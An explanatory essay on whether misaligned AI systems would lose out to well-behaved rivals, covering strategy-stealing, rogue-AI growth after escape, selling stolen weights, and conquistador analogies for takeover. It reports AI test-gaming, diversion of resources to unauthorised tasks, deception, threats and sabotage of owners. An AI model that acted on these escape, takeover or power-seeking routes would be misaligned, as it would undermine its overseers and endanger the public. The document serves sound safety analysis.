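# Can misaligned AI systems be outcompeted by well-behaved ones?

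## What the question asks

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. For example, a coding agent might make a program pass its tests without making the program work. AI safety researchers worry about more serious cases, in which a capable system gathers money, computing power and allies for its own ends. Firms and governments also run capable AI systems, many of which may do roughly what their owners want, though the danger is often pictured as one misaligned system facing humans alone. The question is whether a misaligned system could prosper among better-behaved rivals or would lose out to them. People who have studied it disagree about both the direction and the size of the effect of this competition.

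The strongest version of the hopeful answer is that a misaligned system would face other AI systems as capable as itself. Those systems would hold most of the world's money and computing power, protected by courts, police and contracts. The misaligned system would have to earn or steal whatever it needed while rivals who stand to lose from its success watched, and those rivals could find any method it found. It would therefore grow more slowly than they do and matter less each year.

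*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), an essay by the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak, makes this kind of case using the example of North Korea. With its present weapons, the country might well have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today it is a pariah that ranks 178th in GDP per head. Barak concludes that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to others. He treats intelligence, to a first approximation, as an amount of computing power that its owners can use for attack, defence or ordinary profit. In his view, order holds today because spending on defence and policing exceeds spending by criminals, terrorist groups and rogue states. Better AI lets both sides do more with their resources, so the balance should survive as long as the defenders keep the larger share. He grants that AI may help attackers and defenders to different degrees, which would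 change how large the defenders' share must be.

The example is only partly comforting. North Korea is poor and shunned, and its rivals have contained it, but it has survived its isolation, and Barak himself cites an estimate that it has more than 50 nuclear bombs.

Others expect competition to favor misaligned systems. Being honest and cautious can make a system slower, more expensive or less capable, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. If the tax is large, systems that avoid it should win more business and grow faster than well-behaved ones.

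A well-behaved system obeys the law and does what its developers and users want, even when it could gain by doing otherwise. It does not have to love humanity. Barak defends a similar standard, "robust reasonable compliance", under which the system follows its specification exactly where the specification is clear, follows its spirit elsewhere in a way that ordinary people would find reasonable, and does so even when an adversary supplies part of its input. The condition about gain matters because a misaligned system may also obey the law for as long as doing so benefits it. During that time its record will look the same as a well-behaved system's, and customers and rivals can respond only to what a system does, not to its aims.

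A rogue system is a misaligned system that runs outside the control of any person or organisation, but a misaligned system does not have to be rogue. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies a firm that gives computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent spends part of it on the firm's work and part on an unauthorised task, such as earning a good score on an evaluation without solving the underlying problem. The firm still owns and pays for everything the agent uses.

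AI systems compete, both inside and outside firms, for flexible influence, meaning money, computing power, allies or knowledge that can later serve many different goals. Cash is flexible in this way, unlike a voucher for one restaurant.

### Three contests under one name

Writers on this subject often confuse three contests, which may be called the rogue contest, the market contest and the copying contest. An argument that holds for one can fail for another.

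In the rogue contest, an escaped system faces the AI systems of firms and states. It loses if they find it and shut it down, or if it stays too small to matter. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, an online essay, gives a reason to expect it to lose. The escaped system has to hide from humans and other AIs, improve itself to gain an advantage over those AIs, and accumulate resources for a takeover. But large training runs are conspicuous, so a hidden system cannot carry them out, and without improving it has no advantage. The essay describes these tasks as mutually exclusive, which seems too strong, since a system with some money might rent computing power through a front company and attract little notice. The essay also says the system could avoid this conflict by partnering with a billionaire who shares its desire for power. Such a partner could own the data centre openly.

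A commenter on another essay, *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, argues that the ability a system needs to take over the world rises with the level of technology. A gun, similarly, gives its owner much less power over armed neighbours than over unarmed ones. The commenter expects that large companies and governments will very likely develop powerful AI first, so by the time a small group can release a hostile system, the world will be full of AIs with a stake in stopping it.

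In the market contest, firms sell or deploy misaligned and well-behaved systems side by side, and customers choose among them. A misaligned system can win by pleasing buyers more. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports experiments in which optimising language models to win sales, votes or attention on social media produced misalignment. The paper also notes that firms have an incentive to optimise this way, because the public usually bears the harm when a model misdescribes a product or spreads disinformation, and the firm that deployed it pays only if a court finds it liable. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) reaches a more hopeful result. Under certain conditions, a person who uses many differently misaligned models can get the full benefit of using a single perfectly aligned one, because the providers compete. The user does well even though competition doesn't drive the misaligned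 systems out of the market and every product on offer remains misaligned.

In the copying contest, developers or the agents themselves copy whatever has succeeded, and the most successful types of agent leave the most descendants. A type's fitness is the rate at which it multiplies or expands compared with the average of its population. A population is evolutionarily stable if a small number of agents of a new type cannot take it over. Drivers who all keep to the right form such a population, since the few who try the left do worse. Chassang's *Interactive Alignment* (2026) considers AI agents that all begin as altruists and then drift. Selfish mutants that allocate fewer resources to humans arise within this population, and simple altruism rapidly disappears as they take over.

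The answer can reverse, even within a single paper, depending on whether humans choose the winning AI or the AI that keeps the most resources wins. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) analyses how humans and AIs divide resources. When humans can work with only one of several AIs, the AIs compete to be chosen, which increases the human share. The paper then supposes that AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Giving resources to humans now slows an AI's growth, and a single AI that places too little weight on human welfare is enough to push the human share down to a low level in finite time.

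Competition might also change how misaligned systems behave without replacing them. Pinter distinguishes his approach from evolutionary work such as Chassang's, in which selection acts on an agent's aims. He holds the aims fixed and asks how wages and prices change the agent's temptation to misuse its capacity. If market prices kept that temptation small, the misaligned agents would remain, behaving tolerably for as long as prices stayed favourable.

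### What losing would mean

After one of these contests has run for a long time, the misaligned systems may have died out, kept a small and constant share of the world's resources, come to coexist with well-behaved systems at a large share, or taken over. Barak gives North Korea as an example of the small constant share. Pinter's model allows coexistence on a larger scale. The same economy can settle into a state where AI agents divert little capacity and profits are high, or into one where they divert a lot and both profits and human consumption are low.

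What moves a share up or down is the growth gap, the difference between the rates at which two parties' resources grow. Two savings accounts that pay 5 and 3 per cent have a growth gap of two percentage points, and the better account pulls ahead in the end, however little it held at the start. Write *s* for a system's share of all resources, *g* for the growth rate of its own resources and *ḡ* for the growth rate of the total. The share then changes at the rate

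*s* × (*g* − *ḡ*).

If *g* equals *ḡ*, the system's share stays constant. A misaligned system that holds 1 per cent of the world's computing power and grows exactly as fast as everyone else will still hold 1 per cent when the total is a hundred times larger. A system therefore doesn't lose share just because it has no advantage over its rivals. To outcompete it, they must keep its growth below the average.

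A system can become more powerful even as its share of total power falls. Suppose its computing power grows by 20 per cent a year while everyone else's grows by 30 per cent. After four years it has twice as much computing power as before, but its size relative to the others has fallen by more than a quarter. If harm depends on relative power, as Barak holds, the system has become less dangerous, but it has become more dangerous for any harm that requires a fixed quantity of resources.

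How long the process takes also matters, because a misaligned system that is certain to lose eventually could do a great deal of damage first. Barak is hopeful about the balance of power but does not expect markets alone to make AI safe, since markets and institutions adapt slowly. Commercial aviation had strong reasons to protect its passengers, but its rate of deaths per passenger-kilometre still took 50 years to fall by a factor of roughly 100.

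### What the hopeful answer assumes

The argument that well-behaved systems will win depends on six assumptions. Some of its defenders state them and others take them for granted.

1. Well-behaved rivals exist. If nobody knows how to build capable systems that reliably do what people want, then every competitor is misaligned in its own way. Rivalry might still help users in that situation, as *Emergent Alignment via Competition* suggests, but it could not hand victory to a type of system that nobody has built.

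2. The rivals are about as capable. A heavy alignment tax would make this false, and so would a sudden jump in ability by one system. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay on AI takeover, observes that the order of events is important here. If AIs about as good as humans at software engineering, AI research and computer security exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, then the superhuman ones will arrive in a world already very different from the present one.

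3. The rivals start with more. A large initial lead gives them time, and it supports the strategy-stealing assumption, the premise of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that a human group with similar resources can copy any plan an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, much as one shop can match another's Sunday opening.

4. Others can see misconduct. The relevant quantity is transparency, or how well buyers, partners and overseers can tell what a system will do before they deal with it; a hygiene rating on a restaurant door supplies some. Barak considers detection more important than prevention. A person who wants forbidden help from an AI that merely refuses needs to get past the refusal once, whereas under monitoring the same person has to escape notice with every query.

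5. Misconduct does not pay. Fines and lost customers can bring this about. So can partner exclusion, the refusal to trade or work with agents that break a rule, as when market traders stop giving credit to a merchant who has cheated one of them. But exclusion costs the excluder a customer, and somebody has to be willing to bear that cost.

6. Systems win influence by growth rather than by force. An economic lead is of little use to its holder if a much poorer opponent can destroy or seize it. Barak thinks that very large attacks become disproportionately harder as they grow. He rejects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", according to which some level of technology would devastate civilisation by default.

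These assumptions matter more in some of the three contests than in others. The size of the starting lead matters a great deal for a rogue system that is being hunted. It matters much less where success leads to copying, because a rare type whose fitness stays above the average will become common from almost any starting number. Transparency matters most in the market contest, since customers cannot reward good conduct they cannot recognise. Force may decide the rogue contest but hardly matters in the market one.

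The evidence on these points begins with informal arguments about whether large holdings protect their holders, how quickly a small rogue system could catch up, and whether natural selection favours the ruthless. Economic and evolutionary models come next. They cover markets in which buyers cannot tell good systems from bad, and populations whose members refuse to deal with cheats. A reader can see which premise in these models produces which result. Experiments follow, in which researchers place language-model agents in simulated markets or give one agent the chance to help another misbehave. The conduct of real agents in 2026 comes last, including the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pinter cites the attack as a case of one firm's agents harming another firm.

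## Does holding most of the resources protect their holders?

The main argument that a large majority of resources protects its holders began as a proof about board games. If the second player in noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won, the first player could put a cross anywhere, ignore it, and follow that strategy as if moving second. If the strategy later called for the square with the extra cross, the first player would put a cross on some other square. An extra cross never hurts in this game, so the first player would always win too. The players cannot both win, so the second player cannot have such a strategy.

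Mathematicians call this a strategy-stealing argument. It works only when both players have the same moves with the same results and an extra move never hurts. It fails for chess, where a player sometimes loses only because he has to move, and for modern Go, where White receives extra points for moving second. The proof relies on the first player having every plan available that the second player has, not on his watching and imitating his opponent.

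### From two players to a majority

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proved a related result for many players in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. Each of *n* players chooses an action, and they then divide a single prize. Player *i*'s share, *s*ᵢ, depends on everyone's actions and on some fact *x* about the world that the players may not know. No share is negative, and the shares always add up to the whole prize:

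*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ = 1.

The game is symmetric if players' shares don't depend on their identities, so two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together and may randomize that choice.

Taylor first describes a game in which a majority can expect to take nearly all of the prize. Each player names a number from 1 to 100, and those who named the most popular number split the prize equally. A coalition of more than half the players picks a number at random and has all its members name it, which makes it the most popular. Each outsider has one chance in a hundred of guessing it, so the outsiders together can expect at most 1 per cent of the prize. No strategy can therefore guarantee a minority a worthwhile share in every symmetric game. But the coalition has to keep its number secret, because outsiders who learn it will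 name it too and collect an equal share. Taylor thinks a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

Her main theorem does not depend on such a secret. Suppose one of 100 players is a misaligned AI and the other 99 form a coalition. The coalition finds out how the AI chooses its action, including the odds if it chooses at random, and each of the 99 then independently chooses in the same way. All 100 players are now in the same position and their shares add up to 1, so each expects 1/100 and the coalition expects 99/100, whatever *x* turns out to be. In general, for any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can expect at least that fraction of the prize by splitting into *k* − 1 groups, each as large as the opposition.

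The theorem guarantees the coalition only a share in proportion to its size, as Taylor agreed when a commenter raised the point, and sometimes less. A coalition of 60 per cent, for example, meets the condition only for *k* = 2, so the theorem guarantees it only half. The commenter added that no better theorem is possible, since in some games a coalition just short of two-thirds cannot get more than half. The guarantee also applies only to the average outcome, so if the winner takes everything, an expected share of 99 per cent can mean a 1 per cent chance of ending up with nothing.

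It is also unclear what exactly the coalition should copy, because the best action in the real world depends on an agent's circumstances. If a company beside a river grows rich by building a dam, a company in the desert cannot do the same, but it can copy the habit of surveying the land for cheap energy. Taylor concludes that the "actions" in her theorem have to be general methods for turning one's circumstances into a plan. She does not think it is obvious how to infer such a method from another agent's behaviour.

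Christiano applies the theorem to a world in which humans control 99 per cent of resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent. The humans divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. The strategy-stealing assumption is that every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does. If it holds, then by symmetry, the humans end up with 99 per cent of the influence in expectation. The influence the groups gain has to be flexible because humans don't yet know what they will want in the long run, while the AI may know exactly what it wants.

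He finds the assumption most plausible for gathering resources. An AI can trade shares using the same method whether it trades for its owner or for its own purposes. Other strategies work better for larger groups. For example, an agent might prefer to deal with those who share its values, and a majority can copy this strategy from a minority more easily than the other way round.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an online essay, explains the idea with investment funds. A fund with $1 million mistakenly gives $100,000 to a competitor. It splits the remaining money into nine funds of $100,000, each of which follows the competitor's strategy, so it can expect to keep nine-tenths of their combined wealth. If it could not copy the strategy and the competitor kept earning higher returns, the competitor would eventually have nearly all the money.

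The essay also says that copying might fail, because humans may not understand the AI's strategy or may understand it but be unable to carry it out. A fund might know that its competitor trains a model on past prices but have no engineers who could build one. It could manage without them if it had the competitor's source code and data. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside AI systems, could therefore help, according to the essay. The better people understand an AI's strategies, the more of them they can use themselves.

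### Where the symmetry fails

Christiano lists eleven ways his assumption could fail. Most of them violate a condition of Taylor's theorem: that the players are interchangeable, that the prize has a fixed size, or that everyone is playing for it.

Christiano considers unsolved alignment the most important problem. If every very capable AI turned out to want paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who wanted paperclips and useless to anyone else. The 99 human groups would then have to compete against an opponent that could think better than they could. Institutions could cause a milder form of the same problem. If large organisations work best when they pursue short-term measures of success, society will drift towards what those measures reward. Christiano worries less about this because he thinks institutions are still much weaker than people in the relevant sense.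 He also worries less about values changing between generations, though this has often defeated people's plans. A sixteenth-century nobleman, for example, had no good way to make his great-grandchildren share his exact wishes for the future.

Humans also have to stay alive, and an AI that cares only about paperclips does not need them to. It can threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems people depend on, and humans cannot make the same threat in return. Christiano notes that machines have weaknesses too, since they need power stations and chip factories. Whether humans or machines are easier to hurt depends on engineering and could change. He mentions the extreme option of putting some people into cold storage and reviving them later, which he thinks is workable but almost certainly unnecessary.

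Threats can help a minority even when both sides are equally fragile. Suppose 99 per cent of agents want one thing and 1 per cent want another, and the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it receives half. The majority gains nothing by making the same threat, because it already has almost everything. Taylor's theorem can't cover this case, because the shares in her games add up to 1 whatever the players do. It also can't cover recklessness, where an agent that doesn't mind risking ruin uses a dangerous but productive technology that careful agents avoid. Christiano has no firm view on how serious the threats are. He thinks recklessness matters less, because anyone who wants to cause extinction can do so more easily on purpose than by accident.

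Persuasion gives a misaligned system two more opportunities. If an AI's goal is to do whatever its owner wants, an opponent can defeat it by changing what the owner wants. The owner could avoid this by talking to hardly anyone, but few people would accept that. Some ideas may also be easier to spread than others. Christiano imagines that it might be easier to persuade people of a simple creed, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than of a subtle set of values. Those who hold the simple creed could then recruit followers in a way that nobody else could copy.

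AIs whose goals are easy to write down might also agree on a compromise and act as one, while humans argue about how to govern a joint venture. Christiano expects human institutions to cope with this reasonably well. He also mentions briefly that civilisations like ours may exist inside simulations, and that this could change which strategies are best in ways he cannot predict.

In the remaining failure, people lose influence without any hostile act, because they want many things besides influence over the distant future. If an AI with 1 per cent of resources spends everything on gaining influence, and humans spend a tenth of their 99 per cent, the AI accounts for about 9 per cent of the total effort. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that a majority could partly recover, for instance by taxing savers. In a reply to a reader, he also worried that people may hand their resources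 to an unaligned AI because it seems a good idea at the time. In a talk about a world that has solved technical alignment, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering may still lose to "locust-like" values that seek growth and power for their own sake. They would lose because those who hold them spend resources on things other than growth and power.

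Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough that people can mostly act as if it were. Some readers have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same list of failures. The dispute is partly about what the assumption is for. It works well as a research target, because each failure is a problem that someone could work on. It is much weaker as a forecast, because nearly all the failures would have to be small at once, and Christiano acknowledges that his estimates of their size are guesses.

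He also replies that a large majority doesn't need to copy anything if it can stop the minority. This is important for well-behaved systems because they cannot copy a strategy built on theft or blackmail, so their owners must rely on preventing it.

### Wei Dai's objection

The cryptographer Wei Dai asked Christiano whether an AI that defers to its user could match one that plans for itself, since an unaligned AI might adopt a long-term plan that the user cannot see or understand. Christiano answered that he pictures the aligned AI using the same procedure that the unaligned AI used to find its plan, rather than watching and copying it. Dai replied that this procedure starts from a fixed final goal, which the aligned AI doesn't have. Christiano answered that the aligned AI can look for plans that serve its user or, if it understands nothing about the user, at least for plans that would help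 with many different long-term goals.

Dai then compared this to chess. Someone playing against a superhuman program may see that the program is getting the better position, but he cannot stop it unless he lets a program of his own make all the decisions with the sole aim of winning. Dai sees a basic tension between success in a long competition and "corrigibility", an AI's willingness to let people correct it and to respect what they currently want. The more an AI goes along with its user's mistakes, the worse it will do against an AI that has no user.

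Christiano thinks this misreads what the user would ask for, which is closer to "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it" than to starting a particular car company. A user who accepts the argument for copying would want his AI to gather whatever the others are gathering. This answers part of the objection, because a user can delegate the search for useful resources and keep the right to decide what they are for. But he also has to know that he is still in control, and Christiano agrees that users cannot always tell. His solution is for the AI to act on what they would count as control if they understood the situation, which works only if the AI judges that correctly. Dai also noted that even a one-time loss of influence to unaligned AIs could mean losing much of the future's potential value.

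Dai also suggested that an unaligned AI might gain resources by methods no decent person would want to copy, such as running programs that suffer, and that it might even choose cruel methods so that others would refuse to follow. Christiano was not sure that such a strategy is possible.

Other researchers have turned the assumption into a property that one can require of an AI. *Operationalizing Compatibility with Strategy Stealing* considers a training method that takes in a goal and produces a model to pursue it. For each goal in some set, one measures how strongly the resulting model optimises for that goal. The method is compatible with strategy-stealing if the standard deviation of these measurements is small, meaning that it serves no goal much better than another. If a method instead produced superb models for raising quarterly profit and poor ones for keeping a town pleasant to live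 in, people with easily measured goals would gain at everyone else's expense, even if every model did its best for its owner. A method that served all goals equally badly would still pass the test, but its users would lose to anyone with a better method.

### The cat-food company

The writer Roko Mijic thinks all this focuses too much on what a single AI could do. He imagines a cat food company that abandons its business and tries to conquer the world so that it can make as much cat food as it likes. Its competitors would keep testing new flavours and improving their advertising, and would take its customers. The police and the army, which specialise in stopping coups and start with far more resources, would defeat it. He argues that a misaligned AI firm would be in the same position, because it would face every other AI firm and governments with their own AI, all with an interest in keeping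 property safe. Theft and murder harm their victims far more than they benefit the culprit, so societies keep inventing systems to prevent them.

Mijic's argument doesn't require these other AIs to be aligned. Most people work for money rather than out of devotion to their employer, and customers still get served. Similarly, he says, a firm can behave better than the agents inside it, and an economy better than its firms.

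The part of the argument about competitors holds for a firm that plots openly and neglects its business, but it is weaker for a patient one. A misaligned firm could make excellent cat food for ten years, use the profits to become indispensable, and attempt a coup only once doing so required few resources. It would lose ground to competitors if it diverted resources to the coup too early, but everything it did before then would help it compete.

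The rest of the argument depends on the police being about as capable as the plotters and not misaligned in the same direction. One critic replied to Mijic that the world's AIs may be copies of a few models, and that two copies of a model with the goal of making paperclips have no reason to oppose each other. If the police run on the same model as the cat-food company, their greater resources help the plot. Mijic answered that employers could identify such models and exclude them, and that AIs which dislike their owners could still be paid to report one another. Whether they would take the payment or join the plot is a question about alliances, which this report discusses later.

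The same critic doubted that people could judge between AIs much cleverer than themselves. Two advisers might agree on everything anyone can check within three months but disagree about what a decision will do in five years. Mijic expects advisers to build track records, as professionals do now. Track records help with decisions that come up often, but there are few attempts to compare when a decision can go badly wrong only once.

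Even police who do their job perfectly protect only those the law counts as owners, and the law has left people out before. American slavery lasted for generations in a society with courts, contracts and firm property rights, because those rights did not extend to the enslaved. Another of Mijic's critics points to the enclosures in England, which turned people who had lived off the land into landless labourers while the economy kept growing. Mijic accepts that AIs might one day have a property system that excludes humans, but he thinks it would be very hard to reach by small steps from the present one. He compares the idea to lawyers and accountants conspiring to take all their clients' money. They could write the contracts, but they find it safer to charge high fees. He also observes that pensioners keep their savings although they no longer work. His opponents reply that pensioners have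 working relatives and that today's workers expect to grow old themselves, whereas no AI expects to become human. The cat-food argument is therefore a better reason to think that property rights would survive than that humans would keep their property.

### Can resources change sides?

A more basic objection is that "resources" may be the wrong thing to count. *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, by Xu and Shulman (2021), considers how fast an escaped AI could grow if its former owner began with between a hundred and a million times as many resources. Donald Hobson, a commenter, objected that this comparison treats an agent's resources as a definite quantity that grows slowly through reinvestment, and assumes that a rich agent can survive any sabotage by a poor one. But thieves steal money, and property that belongs to one party on paper may in practice serve another. In his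 example, the American nuclear arsenal would be no advantage over an AI that could trick commanders into firing it where the AI wanted.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed, and in the same discussion he listed differences between the positions of an escaped AI and its former owner. The owner might still depend on a copy of the same AI, which could refuse to help or secretly sabotage the owner's plans. The law would restrain only the owner. The escaped AI could also cause a catastrophe that left everyone poor, which would favor whoever had started with the least. But the owner may be able to ask a government to bomb the escaped AI's computers.

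Kokotajlo's best-known evidence is three small expeditions of the early sixteenth century that defeated much larger powers. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and two years later he took the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor at a meeting and ruled through him for months. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with around a thousand European soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, although his enemies had more cannons in several battles.

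Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of this. The invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy, which he attributes to their experience of earlier conquests. They knew which promises they could break and which people they could turn against each other. He concludes that an AI that starts with a tiny share of the world's resources might take over with a moderate advantage over its opponents. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as mostly diplomatic. The conqueror persuades people to obey him, and they do so partly because he wins battles and partly because they expect others to obey him too. Each success brings him allies who help with the next, so he never has to be stronger than everyone at once.

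Several readers thought Kokotajlo had underestimated the role of disease. Smallpox killed huge numbers in Mexico, and the Incas were suffering from both an epidemic and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox also struck Cortés's local allies, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success. After reading several histories, he kept his original view. Others have argued that the gap in weapons was wider than he allows, and that Aztec weapons could do little against Spanish armour. He points out that many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good.

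A better reply is that most of Cortés's army was local. At the final assault on the Aztec capital he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000, so the two sides may have been about the same size by then. Cortés had won over people who already resented Aztec rule. The local majority had never been united, and much of it joined the coalition that won. This confirms Hobson's point that resources can change sides. It also suggests that the side that ends up with most of the resources wins, so what matters is how much of the world's wealth and force would stay with its current holders under pressure.

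The conquistadors' enemies also knew almost nothing about them, while the companies and governments opposing a rogue AI might own very similar AIs and could ask them what it was likely to try. Kokotajlo's cases show that a moderate advantage can overcome a large difference in numbers, but they are no evidence that a rogue system could do it without one. Japan in the 1850s faced Western powers that had much better weapons, but kept its independence and modernised. One suggested explanation is that the Japanese were not outmatched in diplomacy as the Aztecs and Incas had been.

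Conquest may also become harder as it succeeds. Commenters on Kokotajlo's talk asked why no empire has covered the world if each victory makes the next one easier. One estimated that large empires before modern times rarely grew beyond about 60 million people, and that the Mongols, who reached about 110 million, split up within a generation. Slow communication and quarrels over succession seem to have been among the causes. An AI that could copy itself and communicate instantly might not have those problems, so this argument is less reassuring when applied to AI.

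### Attack and defence

How well a majority of resources protects its holders also depends on how many resources attack requires compared with defence. Barak expects the present balance to survive better AI as long as defenders keep spending more. One of Christiano's readers disagrees, arguing that current technology favours attackers so heavily that a hidden group with 0.25% of the world's resources would probably win. The reader gives no calculation for that figure, but compares the situation to a duel in which one cowboy realises too late that the winning strategy was to shoot first.

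This is a poor objection to strategy-stealing, since both cowboys could have planned from the beginning to shoot first. It is still a good reason not to rely on numbers, because a majority cannot strike first at an opponent it doesn't suspect exists, and a small group planning a single decisive blow has a strong reason to stay hidden.

Secrecy can let an attacker overcome defenders who have far more resources. Suppose defenders with 99 units of strength must guard 100 places, and losing any one of them would be fatal. If they spread their strength evenly, each place gets 0.99 units, so an attacker with one unit will be slightly stronger at whichever place it chooses. But if the defenders learn of the attack in time, they can send everything to that place and outnumber the attacker by 99 to 1.

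Holding most of the resources helps more when one act of defence protects many places. Once a company has repaired a flaw in a widely used program, it can send the repair to every computer that runs the program, so a majority with 99 times the computing power for finding flaws gains a great deal from that advantage. It is harder to protect people from a new disease this way, because a vaccine takes time to test and manufacture, and then people have to agree to take it. A large majority of resources should therefore protect its holders better against an AI that breaks into computers than against one that can make and release a new disease.

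## Could a rogue system catch up from a small start?

A rogue system that cannot win with one decisive blow has to grow until its rivals can no longer stop it. How long this takes depends on how far behind it starts and on the growth gap. Suppose its rival starts with *R* times as much wealth, and the two fortunes grow at constant continuous rates, *g*₁ for the rogue and *g*₂ for the rival. A continuous rate compounds at every instant, so a fund that gains 10 per cent over a year has a continuous rate of ln(1.10), or about 9.5 per cent. The rogue draws level after

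*T* = ln(*R*) / (*g*₁ − *g*₂) years.

The formula follows from the ratio of the rogue's wealth to its rival's. This ratio starts at 1/*R*, and after *t* years it has been multiplied by e to the power (*g*₁ − *g*₂)*t*. The rogue catches up when this factor reaches *R*, which never happens if *g*₁ − *g*₂ is zero or negative.

Xu and Shulman give the example of an employee with $100 million who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund, which has 10,000 times as much. They suppose that unethical business practices give the employee a "2x higher yearly growth rate", and conclude that the two would have similar capital after 13 years. This is correct if the employee's wealth doubles each year relative to the fund's, because closing a 10,000-fold gap takes about 13.3 doublings.

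A commenter called Hoagy understood the example differently, with the fund earning 5 per cent a year and the employee earning 10 per cent. He calculated that the employee would take 189 years to catch up. He divided 9.21 by ln(1.05), as though the employee gained 5 per cent on the fund each year. The actual gain is about 4.8 per cent (1.10 divided by 1.05 is about 1.048), and dividing by ln(1.10/1.05) instead gives about 198 years.

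The answers differ so much because "twice the growth rate" can mean two things. It can mean that the employee's wealth doubles each year relative to the fund's, which requires a return of 110 per cent if the fund earns 5 per cent. Hoagy uses it to mean twice the fund's return, or 10 per cent. The growth gap is then about a fifteenth as large, so catching up takes about fifteen times as long. The size of the initial disadvantage matters much less, because the catch-up time depends only on its logarithm.

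| Rival's initial lead | Relative wealth doubles each year | 10 per cent against 5 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 6.6 years | 99 years |
| 10,000 times | 13.3 years | 198 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 19.9 years | 297 years |

Few investors can double their money every year by trading, but a fund can grow that fast if customers hand it their savings. Hoagy gives the example of BlackRock and other large managers of passive funds. They came to control trillions of dollars, and he understands that they did so with small price advantages and no better strategy. How fast a rogue system can grow may therefore depend on whether people will trust it with their money.

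The formula also holds only if the growth gap stays constant and nobody shuts the rogue down. A small business may double each year at first but slow down once it has filled its niche. If the authorities have a 20 per cent chance each year of finding and stopping the rogue, it has about a 5 per cent chance of lasting the 13.3 years.

A rogue AI that runs as many copies can survive losing some of them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses AI agents that would pay for their own operation without human involvement. According to the paper, a population of such agents persists if it adds copies faster than others shut them down. To catch up, it must also grow faster than its rivals. A population that adds copies at 60 per cent a year and loses them at 40 per cent grows by only 20 per cent, so it falls behind rivals that grow at 30 per cent. Defenders can therefore keep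 the rogue's share from rising without finding every copy, though the copies they miss could still do damage.

### Selling the weights

The hedge-fund employee may be richer than the $100 million suggests. Xu and Shulman point out that an employee who knows the fund's trading strategies could sell them to other funds, and that this knowledge might make the employee's share of the fund's total wealth closer to 10 per cent than to 0.01 per cent. Starting ten times poorer instead of 10,000 times poorer would cut the wait from 13.3 years to 3.3 in the fast case, and from 198 years to about 50 in the slow one.

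A rogue AI is in a similar position because it has its own weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. In Xu and Shulman's example, a company has spent $1 trillion training a model and is the only seller of its services. The model escapes and offers its weights to a competitor.

To estimate the price, they first assume that the monopoly is worth one to three times the cost of training, following an argument by Paul Christiano. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and collected six months of enormous profits. Investors who foresee this will bid up the price of computers and researchers until a powerful model returns perhaps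 three times its cost, but not thirty.

Xu and Shulman then assume that a second seller would halve the total profit, and that the buyer of the weights would win between 10 and 50 per cent of the market. They conclude that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to the buyer. The lower figure is 10 per cent of $500 billion, but the same steps give $750 billion at the upper end, so their $1.5 trillion seems to leave out the halving. Either way, a system that escaped with no money could be worth a substantial fraction of what its developer spent on it.

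The weakest assumption is that competition only halves the profit. Ben Pace, another commenter, objected that two sellers can keep undercutting each other until the price reaches the cost of production. Xu replied that he was unsure. He said perfect competition would in theory push the price down to the cost of serving one more customer, which is very low for software, but he had searched briefly for real data and found none. A buyer who expected a price war would offer far less than $50 billion.

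Xu and Shulman also mention that customers may stay with the original seller, that courts may act against pirated intellectual property, and that buyers may distrust a rogue AI. A buyer in another jurisdiction might worry less about the courts, and might pay more if export controls had kept it from getting the technology legally. Distrust is harder to avoid, because the buyer would be acquiring a system that had already escaped from one owner, and would have to make it safe before giving it valuable work. The rogue would gain only money if the buyer succeeded, but if the buyer failed, it would also gain copies of itself inside a rich company, which might be worth more to it than the payment.

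### How quickly an escaped model goes out of date

Weights also lose their value as other models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap between the best closed models and those anyone can download at four to eight months. The four-month figure comes from a general index of benchmarks, and the eight-month figure, an upper bound, comes from tests by the non-profit METR of how long a task AI systems can complete. A company that expects a free equivalent within eight months has no reason to pay more for stolen weights than the extra profit it can make from them in that time.

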